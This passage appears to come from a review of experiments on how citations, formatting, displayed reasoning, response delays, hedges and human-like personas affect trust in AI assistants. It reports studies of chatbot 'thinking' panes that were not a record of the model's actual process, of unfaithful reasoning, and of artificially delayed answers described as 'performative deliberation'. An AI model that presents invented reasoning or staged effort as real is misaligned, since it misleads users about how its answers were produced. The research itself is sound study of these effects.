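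For the group with references, the researchers also replaced one link in three of seven answers, chosen at random for each person, with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. They left out the other two answers because Google's own version was already faulty. Its answer on how governments fight inflation, for example, cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". With the bad links, trust fell by 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same comparison produced differences of 0.01 to 0.03 in groups where the researchers changed nothing.

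Li and Aral describe this as evidence that references increase trust even when they are hallucinated. But only one link in an answer was bad, so the experiment shows that a single bad reference does little to reduce trust. It did not test an answer whose references were all invented.

Users' choices show the same pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and picked the better response. People tended to pick responses that were longer or had more citations, although length mattered only about half as much for simple factual questions.

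For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited, then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning.

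This is a correlation, and responses with many citations may be better in other ways. "Irrelevant" also covered pages on a related topic and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said, so a voter would have had to read the page to notice the problem. Votes record only which response people preferred, and someone might like having links for further reading without the links making them trust the answer more.

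*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several ways of marking how reliable a chatbot's answers are. Labels showing the source and labels showing the system's confidence scored highest on trust, by small margins. Before participants learned which answers were right, they trusted right answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than wrong ones. After they learned, the differences in trust between the labels largely disappeared.

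### What happens when people check

Participants rarely checked the citations. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone held the mouse over a citation to see the web address, which takes much less effort than opening the page and reading it. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, and 42% of participants did it at least once. They were more likely to check when they saw five citations than when they saw one.

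People who checked the citations tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to check. When participants checked random citations, they gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. They seem to have treated a useless citation the same as a missing one. They did not trust the next few answers less either, although an irrelevant link is a reason to distrust the system that supplied it.

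In Li and Aral's experiment, participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page, with most of the extra time on the first few answers. A bad link in the first answer still had no detectable effect on trust. The researchers counted all clicks on the page together, so their data don't show how many people opened a reference.

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were more useful. All the links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so someone who opened one had a good chance of discovering the mistake. People opened at least one source for 22% to 28% of the answers that had them. When answers had no explanation, adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. If the drop in acceptance of wrong answers came only from people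 who opened a source, more than a third of those people must have changed their minds.

Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when Theta gave no explanation, but by only 6 when it gave one, as real assistants usually do. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Most participants in that case still ended with the wrong answer, so the sources probably reassured some people who were mistaken.

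A reference is good evidence if the page exists, supports the specific claim and is itself correct. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that even a correctly cited passage can be false or misleading out of context, so a system that cites accurately may still repeat its sources' errors. A reference that the reader doesn't open is evidence for an answer only if the assistant supplies better references when it is right than when it is wrong. The website that Ding and colleagues built did not do this, because it attached search results to everything.

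It also helps if a citation leads directly to the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that analyses records of events over time. Its citations linked each claim to the step in the analysis that produced it. Participants rated incorrect statements as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had the program code or no explanation. These citations show readers what the chatbot did with the data, whereas a reader given a link to a long article has to find the relevant sentence.

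### Headings, bold text and lists

There is much less evidence about formatting. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same right and wrong answers with and without headings, bold text and lists, and measured what they believed. The layout experiment in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* comes closest, but it did not test headings or bold text separately. Kim and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's answers varied greatly in form and ran from 48 to 213 words, so they told it to write a single paragraph. This let them study explanations and sources separately from formatting, but it meant they could not test the effect of formatting itself.

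The other available results concern preference. For *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people, including the paper's first author, read 30 pairs of responses and chose the one in each pair they would rather read and use. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 13 points, which is consistent with no preference. In examples from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), the language model GPT-4 ranked one response below another, then ranked it higher after the researchers added bold text or lists. That matters for companies that use models to rank other models, but it is not evidence about what human readers believe.

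Research on processing fluency gives some reason to expect that clear formatting would make an answer more believable. Clear formatting might also make errors easier to find. Readers can more easily notice a missing step when a recipe is a numbered list, or two figures that don't add up when they are in a table. Formatting that matches the structure of the content helps readers judge the answer.

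A model's use of headings and lists is often only a habit, which Freeburg attributes to training on websites full of them and to human raters who favoured well-organised answers. Neither cause has much to do with whether a particular answer is true, so a model could format an invented legal rule the same way as a real one. Lists can also make reasoning harder to check, because they often leave out words such as "because" and "unless" that show how one claim depends on another.

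## Displayed reasoning, pauses and confident wording

People often judge a piece of work by how much effort seems to have gone into it, a tendency psychologists call the *effort heuristic*. In a 2004 study, Kruger and colleagues found that people rated a poem or painting more highly if they believed it had taken longer to make. Buell and Norton found something similar in 2011 with simulated travel and dating websites. Users valued a site more when they watched a display of it searching than when they got identical results at once, regardless of how much the site actually searched.

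People may not give machines the same credit. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which reviews this research, also cites a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate than fast ones. Participants apparently thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so they did not see slowness as a sign of quality.

Confident wording works in a similar way, because a person who sounds sure has often checked or knows the subject well. An assistant doesn't need words like "certainly" to sound confident. Ibrahim and colleagues note that users take a plain statement as confident when it expresses no doubt.

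### Displayed reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many chatbots display some form of "thinking" while the user waits. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how such a display affects people who ask for personal advice. The 234 participants each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had brought up a difficult feeling. The chatbot answered each with a short suggestion, which GPT-4o generated from the same instructions for everyone.

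Two groups first saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds, with text about giving emotional support for one group and about expertise for the other. The third group saw no pane.

| Average rating | Emotional pane | Expertise pane | No pane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

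The differences in competence were not statistically significant. The emotional pane made the chatbot seem warmer than no pane did, and the expertise pane raised the score for understanding and trust. Only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, so the result may mostly reflect a feeling of being understood.

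GPT-4o wrote the text in the pane in response to a separate instruction to describe the chatbot's values and intentions, so the text was not a record of how the model arrived at its suggestion. One participant, who felt guilty about seeing too little of their parents, read that the chatbot would rely on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot then suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits. Another participant concluded from the pane that the information came from reliable sources. Some people were disappointed when basic advice followed such a description.

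Cox and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was good or whether anyone followed it. The group with no pane also had no five-second pause, so comparisons with that group can't separate the effect of the text from that of the pause. However, the two panes lasted equally long, and participants found the chatbot more emotionally responsive with the emotional one, so the wording had some effect of its own.

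Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, varied the quality of the reasoning an assistant displayed. They gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is a city on the American West Coast. The assistant answered no and gave its reasoning in steps. In the flawed version, the first step placed Miami in California, but the conclusion was still that Miami is not on the West Coast. Some versions ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt about the reasoning. The reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant clicked a button.

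Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt and 91% when it had neither. Expressing certainty rather than doubt thus raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, while correct rather than flawed reasoning raised it by 8. The timing of the reasoning had no significant effect, but with only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

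The answers seem to have been right throughout, so people who accepted one despite its flawed reasoning made no mistake. The experiment shows that expressing doubt can lead people to reject right answers, but it can't show whether expressing certainty leads them to accept wrong ones. Every group saw at least some of the reasoning, so the experiment also can't show whether displaying it raises trust. In their comments, participants often described checking the steps, and some became wary when the reasoning contradicted the answer.

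Even reasoning without visible mistakes may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Sun and colleagues cite several studies of such *unfaithful* reasoning, the latest from 2026. This matters less to a reader who can check each step, because a sound argument supports its conclusion however the model reached it. But a reader who can't follow the steps, and is reassured only because the model seems to have worked carefully, is relying on the displayed reasoning to be an accurate record of that work.

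### Pauses before an answer

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a pause alone makes an answer seem better. The researchers recruited 240 Americans who regularly used AI assistants, and each did three tasks with the help of GPT-4o, such as inventing a slogan or weighing a promotion against a job offer. Each person was randomly assigned a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began to appear. The server requested each answer immediately and held back the text until the time was up, so the wait did not depend on the difficulty of the question.

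On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after waits of 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. They rated usefulness slightly higher after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). That difference could well be due to chance, since the researchers tested seven ratings and the overall effect on usefulness had a *p*-value of 0.028.

The length of the wait had no significant effect on trust in the information, the number of requests people made or how often they copied the assistant's text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people trust slow answers more. Because the tasks were open-ended, it also doesn't show whether a pause makes people more likely to accept errors.

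Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking or processing. The most common comment, from 63 people, was that the delay made little or no difference. Others suspected a bad connection or another technical problem, especially after the longest waits.

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing or research tools might deliberately slow some responses. They recognise that this could be deceptive, because users can't easily check how long the computer needed. They cite a researcher who calls such timing tricks "performative deliberation", and recommend that designers explain artificial pacing or let users control it.

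People may be less patient in other settings. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), participants talked with virtual characters that replied at different speeds. Most said they would use the fastest system, and they rejected the slowest.

### Answers that appear word by word

Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, displaying the text as the model produces it. Chen and colleagues studied the effect of streaming outside the laboratory, using records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused an answer that the same model had already given to the same question, deciding at random whether to do so.

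Reused answers typically took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, while new answers to the same questions took 4.3 seconds. The researchers had votes on 265 texts in both situations. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost at once. When it appeared almost at once, visitors were also about 7 percentage points more likely to call it incorrect, relative to the answer beside it, and 23 points less likely to call it complete.

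The comparison of identical texts was not randomised, but the researchers found a similar penalty of about 26 points when they used the site's random choice to compare answers to the same question. Part of the penalty seems to come from the contrast with another answer that is still being written. A reused answer got 3.0 percentage points fewer thumbs-up reactions when the answer beside it was new, but only 1.4 points fewer when both were reused.

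Voters may have seen text that appeared gradually as evidence of more work, or found it easier to follow. The data can't distinguish these explanations. In either case, people described a preference that depended on delivery as a judgment about content, which makes such votes a less reliable measure of how good a text is.

Slower answers were not detectably more likely to win when both answers appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues compared answers that were slower than usual because of heavy demand on the companies running the models. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by somewhere between -5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. It also reduced the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. These delays affected the whole time an answer took, whereas Tan and colleagues varied only the time before the first word, so the two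 results don't contradict each other.

Some products offer a slower mode in which the model reasons for longer to improve its accuracy, and a user who chooses that mode for a hard problem may well get a better answer. Within a single mode, however, the length of a wait is hard to interpret because it depends on the length of the answer and how busy the servers are, as well as on reasoning time. If a model spends the most time on the questions that are hardest for it, its slowest answers could even be the ones most likely to be wrong, although they might have been worse without the extra time.

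### Certainty and hedging

A *hedge* is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

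In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. They could use any sources they wanted, and most also had a fictitious AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge. These participants agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. Their own answers were also more accurate (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller, statistically nonsignificant effects.

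The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedging probably helped because the AI was so unreliable. People with no AI got 74.2% of the questions right, mostly by searching the internet, so almost anything that made the others rely less on the AI was likely to improve their results. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, accuracy was about the same for hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%), which suggests the hedges made people more careful in general. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to reject right answers.

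First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but hardly changed their ratings of its trustworthiness.

Hedges that models produce on their own carry some information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models whose weights are public, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was a good reason to be suspicious. The absence of a hedge was much less useful, because unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, only slightly below the rate of about 44% for all answers. The researchers instructed the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging.

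Sadi and colleagues also removed essential information from each question. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% of wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. A user would have had little chance of telling from the wording that the model was guessing.

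### Hedges on the right answers

A hedge is more useful if it mainly accompanies wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. In each game, a person described a piece, and an AI chose one from a set the person couldn't see. The 210 participants took the person's role, read the AI's messages and decided whether to accept its choices. Only about 36% of the choices were right.

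| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

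The description helped because participants could compare the piece with what the person had asked for. It did not make the AI sound less confident. Hedges on wrong choices reduced mistaken acceptance further, although the additional drop was barely statistically significant. The researchers could put hedges on the wrong choices because they knew which ones were wrong, which a real assistant doesn't know.

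In the last condition, the researchers asked the model to estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were spread over many pieces. The hedges were little better than random, since 69% of the choices that received one (29 of 42) were wrong, compared with 64% of all choices. When a right choice received a hedge, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Participants distinguished right from wrong choices less well than with the description alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

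Poelitz and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty estimates had an AUC of 0.65 across the whole game, but only 0.5, no better than guessing, for the choices that participants judged. A model's uncertainty may be a better guide in other tasks, as it was with the exam and trivia questions that Steyvers and colleagues used. Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual pieces of text made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect its errors.

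## Human-like voice, face and first-person speech

First-person hedges had a clearer effect than impersonal ones in the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, perhaps because the word "I" made the doubt sound like a person's own. A name, a voice or a face can also make an assistant seem like a person. Attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to a machine is called *anthropomorphism*. Critics fear that human-like design leads users to trust assistants more than they should.

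Designers of early voice assistants often avoided the first person. Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, quote Apple's guidance for Siri to "avoid using personal pronouns". Chatbots use them freely. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in conversations with models such as GPT-4o and found first-person pronouns so much more common than other signs of personhood that it charted them separately.

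### Computers as social actors

Much of this research draws on a psychological theory from the early 1990s. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people automatically apply social rules to them. Human brains evolved when only living things, and mostly other humans, behaved socially, so a computer that gives praise or takes turns in a conversation should set off the same reactions as a person would. The theory does not require anyone to believe that the computer is a person. Reeves and Nass thought the reactions were unconscious and that experience with computers would not remove them.

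Their best-known experiment, from 1994, used a computer that had no face or voice but called itself "this computer". It taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated its performance on the same machine, and ten others did so on an identical machine in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. People tend to be kinder when someone asks for feedback about themselves than when a third party asks, and the students seemed to extend this courtesy to the computer. Later studies reviewed in *Talking body* found that people preferred computers that flattered them and rated a computer more positively when it was labelled a teammate.

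Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 participants from a Dutch university's database. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. The 1994 difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, and the new data make a difference larger than about a third of a standard deviation unlikely.

This is good evidence against the claim that the reaction is automatic and permanent, but it covers only politeness to a desktop computer. Participants may also have assumed that the two machines were connected and been polite to both. Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new, and cites a study in which people's enthusiasm for a chatbot friend faded over three weeks. But the replication did not vary novelty, and the other evidence for the explanation is uneven. To reconcile that evidence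 with the explanation, Heyselaar has to count robots as new in a 2016 study that found a social reaction and as familiar in a 2021 study that did not.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, because they are recent and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. That is reasonable, although people may be getting used to chatbots too. According to research cited in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), users become less polite during a conversation with an AI, and do so faster than with a person. Users who are polite to a chatbot also may not believe its answers.

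### Speech and the word "I"

Cohn and colleagues review several experiments in which a voice increased trust. In a 2014 experiment, people in a simulated self-driving car trusted it more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. In a 2018 experiment, people invested more money with a system that spoke in a standard southern British accent than with one that had a regional accent, but only when the system had been paying them well.

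In one experiment, 2,165 American participants each asked a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same answers as text, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

Participants who heard the voice saw the system as more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate. The increase in accuracy ratings was larger for health advice than for medication or career advice. But the voice did not raise ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness. It also did not affect how risky participants thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere.

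Using "I" did not make the system seem more human-like. Participants rated medication answers as more accurate and less risky when the system used "I", but rated career answers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers suggest that "I" might make the system sound like an expert on medication but like someone giving an opinion on careers. Since the effects were opposite in two of five subjects and there was none overall, the safer conclusion is that the experiment found no consistent effect. The test was also weak because "I" appeared only in an opening phrase, which participants may have stopped reading after a few answers.

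In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), sixteen people looked up health information through a chat page, an Amazon Echo speaker and a home-made talking robot, all connected to GPT-4. They trusted the information more from the chat page than from the robot (*p* = 0.024), though this result would not remain significant after a strict correction for three comparisons. The difference between the chat page and the speaker was far from significant (*p* = 0.628), although the paper's summary says that participants trusted text more than both alternatives.

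In interviews, participants gave practical reasons for preferring text. Many were used to looking up health information in writing. They also found reading easier than listening, and liked being able to reread an answer or show it to a doctor. Participants in the study by Cohn and colleagues always had the text in front of them, so they kept these advantages when a voice was added. That may be one reason speech seemed to help in that study but not in this one.

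A human appearance doesn't always increase trust either. *Friendly-Bot* tested a chatbot that people talked to about friendships and romantic relationships. They preferred a robot-looking version to a human-looking one, and trusted it more when the conversation was about good experiences. This is the opposite of what we would expect if looking human simply increased trust, though trusting a chatbot as a confidant is different from trusting its facts.

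### Names, photographs and writing style

In a larger and more recent experiment, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had eight versions, one for each combination of the three cues below. Participants rated how human-like the chatbot was on a seven-point scale.

| Cue | Human-like version | Machine-like version | Difference in perceived human-likeness |
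|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Friendly, with small talk | Distant and procedural | 0.29 |
| Picture | Photo of a person | Image of a computer | 0.20 (borderline significance) |
| Name | David | A code such as "bot#156" | 0.01 |

The name made almost no difference. The largest effect came from the combination of writing style and non-verbal elements such as the "thinking" dots.

The researchers measured two kinds of trust. *Cognitive trust* is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability, which is close to what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called ability. *Affective trust* rests on a feeling that the adviser cares, which is closer to benevolence. Neither kind differed significantly among the eight versions, and none of the three cues significantly affected either.

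Yet participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Mao and colleagues found a similar mismatch between correlations and design effects when they varied the number of functions on a page.

### What the correlations can show

Perceived human-likeness is a judgment by the user, not a feature of the design. Two people can look at the same photo of David and rate the chatbot very differently. Whatever causes the difference, such as a tendency to give everything high ratings or a general enthusiasm for technology, may also affect their trust. Trust could also come first, if a user who gets a sensible answer decides that the chatbot understands her and so finds it more human.

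In the investment experiment, for example, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance tended to rate the chatbot as more human-like and to report more affective trust. Adjusting for self-rated knowledge would lower the correlation between human-likeness and affective trust only from 0.59 to about 0.55. But many other traits could matter, and most are harder to measure.

Random assignment solves the problem for the cue itself. Participants who saw David's photo were on average no more enthusiastic about technology than those who saw a computer, so any reliable difference in trust between the groups would have to come from the photo. The lack of a significant difference is therefore more informative than the correlations. It is still not proof that the cues have no effect, because they changed perceived human-likeness so little. If the correlations were entirely causal, and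 the cues worked only by making the chatbot seem human, the expected effect would be:

change in trust = change in perceived human-likeness × correlation (with both changes in standard deviations)

The fully human-like version scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on human-likeness than the fully machine-like one. On the most generous reading of the correlations, that difference would raise cognitive trust by 0.35 × 0.39 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations and affective trust by 0.35 × 0.59 ≈ 0.21. With about 157 people per version, the experiment had roughly a 23% chance of detecting the first effect and a 45% chance of detecting the second, so it can't rule out a small effect of this kind. But even on that reading, replacing a bot code, a computer icon and a stiff manner with their human equivalents would raise either kind of trust by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

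Reani and colleagues interpret their results more causally. They used a *mediation model*, which divides an association into steps, and concluded that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. But participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like rated its recommendation as slightly riskier overall (a correlation of 0.10). The reduction appears only in the part of the association that the model attributes to trust, and the researchers did not randomly vary how much participants trusted the chatbot.

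In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) showed 536 people in China a video about sleep, presented by either a stylised 3D character or a realistic digital woman who gestured and greeted the viewer. Both videos displayed an "AI-generated" label throughout. The realistic presenter gave people a stronger sense that someone was there. People who had this sense tended to find the presenter credible, and those who found her credible tended to trust the information. The researchers point out that they randomised only which presenter people saw, and that participants answered the questions about presence, credibility and trust at the same time.

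In their model, the presenter's direct effect on trust was close to zero. The direct effect excludes any influence through presence and credibility, so she may still have affected trust. The more human-like video was also 28 seconds longer and included extra conversational material, so comparing average trust between the groups would not have isolated the effect of her appearance.

### Surveys of regular users

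Surveys can include people who have used an assistant for months, which few experiments do, but the correlations they find cannot establish what causes what. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, asked 173 Americans about using ChatGPT and Google to find information. On scales from 1 to 5, the 113 who used both every day rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.30 and its human-likeness at 3.97. The 60 who used only Google daily rated ChatGPT at 3.47 and 3.03.

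Daily users of ChatGPT also agreed more strongly that they would prefer it because it is human-like, "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.52 against 2.72). They agreed about as strongly when the reason was that ChatGPT is easier to use (3.54) or conversational (3.48). They may simply like ChatGPT, and people who like a tool are more likely to use it daily, trust it and put up with its mistakes. The survey gives no reason to think that human-likeness persuades them to do so.

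The same difficulty affects a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen and his team at the University of Kansas. According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published in October 2026, people who saw their assistant as more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more perceived less security risk and were less inclined to give it up. The team found no direct link between human-likeness and perceived risk. The headline goes further than the evidence because the team didn't vary the assistants' voices. Some people may enjoy a voice assistant more because they aren't worried about privacy. The survey also concerned security, not accuracy, and a user could feel safe with a device but still doubt its answers.

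Letting people customise an assistant raises a similar problem. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality while they talked to it. Afterwards, participants trusted the chatbot more and saw it as more human-like. The study had no comparison group using the same chatbot without sliders, so the increase may have come only from spending an hour with a chatbot that worked.

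### Experiments across countries

Most of this research comes from a few rich countries. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,500 people in ten countries to talk to GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers did the work at Google, which sells its own chatbot.

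In the first experiment, 1,100 people talked to the same version of the chatbot for about four minutes. About 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

Three-quarters of participants chose the "conscious" side of a scale on the questionnaire. But when they explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). A questionnaire can therefore make beliefs about a machine's mind seem more prominent than they are in ordinary use.

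The second experiment varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 people in six of the countries. One version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral style. Another had a human emoji, a local name such as Alex, informal language and a varying reply speed. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was sociable and warm. All participants knew they were talking to a language model.

People rated the version with all the human-like features 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the version with none, but they did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers used a *trust game*, in which a player decides how much of a stake to hand over to a partner. In the standard game, the amount grows when it is handed over, and the partner chooses how much to give back. Participants could entrust the chatbot with up to 100 points. The average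 amounts entrusted by those who had talked to the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. With about 600 people in each group, a true difference of more than about 0.12 standard deviations is unlikely.

This null result is much more convincing than the one in the investment experiment. The most human-like version did lead people to send more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation, so a company that measured engagement would see an improvement even though trust had not changed.

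People in Brazil reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while people in Japan reported less trust in the version that had a human name and informal style but was not sociable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when human-likeness is inauthentic. They rightly call these comparisons exploratory, because each version had about 100 people per country, and testing six outcomes for three human-like versions in six countries makes 108 comparisons. About five of those would be significant at the usual threshold by chance alone. The experiment shows that the average effect on trust in the game was close to zero, but it would take a separate, larger study to confirm that Brazilians and Japanese respond in opposite ways.

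### Competence, goodwill and reliance

Cohn and colleagues found that people rate an answer as more accurate when they hear it as well as read it. This is the best-supported effect on perceived ability, the component of trust most relevant to accuracy. However, the evidence comes from only one experiment, which was large and randomised but used scripted answers and a synthetic voice from several years ago. The two largest experiments on names, pictures and a human-like style in text found no reliable effect on how competent the assistant seemed.

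Human-likeness is more closely associated with goodwill. In the investment experiment, it correlated more strongly with affective trust, which fits the link with benevolence that Mao and colleagues found. A machine that seems like a person may plausibly also seem capable of caring. But when researchers randomly varied the human-like cues, affective trust did not reliably rise. People also did not entrust the chatbot with more points in the trust game, which depends on the partner's fairness and little on its knowledge.

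People's beliefs about an assistant's mind can also change separately from how they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, without changing the interface. In experiments with 470 and 604 participants, the companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In the second experiment, participants also looked up facts with a model's help, and those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. That video had not changed beliefs about mental capacities in the first experiment, so it may have helped by explaining how the models produce text rather than by making them seem less human.

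The experiments on voices, names and faces measured trust but not whether people accepted more wrong answers, so they don't show how these features affect reliance. Speech could increase mistakes without increasing trust. A listener who hears a drug dose once can't look back at it or compare it with the previous sentence, as the participants who preferred text pointed out.

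## Warm and conversational personas

Wording alone can make an assistant seem friendly, even without a name, a face or a voice. Psychologists distinguish *warmth*, the impression that someone is friendly and means well, from perceived competence. Warmth is close to what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called benevolence, so a warmer assistant should seem more benevolent almost by definition. *Why we believe chatbots* makes the less obvious argument that people also believe more of what a warmer assistant tells them, because they interpret politeness and responsiveness as signs of competence.

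Unlike a logo or a photograph, a warm tone often comes from training the model itself, which can change the answers as well. Tone can therefore matter twice, and the two effects multiply:

errors accepted = questions asked × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users accept

In the earlier example of a plain interface, the assistant was wrong 20% of the time and users accepted 45% of its wrong answers, or 90 errors per 1,000 questions. If a warmer persona raised the error rate to 27% and the acceptance rate to 50%, users would accept 135. Together, these modest changes would increase the number of accepted errors by half.

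### False health advice in two styles

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested how conversational style affects users, using an assistant that gave everyone false information. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one sample question, and it replied in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. Some of the information was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants then rated the credibility of the information they received.

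Participants found the false information more credible in the more conversational style. Both groups used a chatbot, so this is not just the advantage of conversation over static text that *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reported. The effect may have been small, because with about 240 people per style, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would have been statistically significant.

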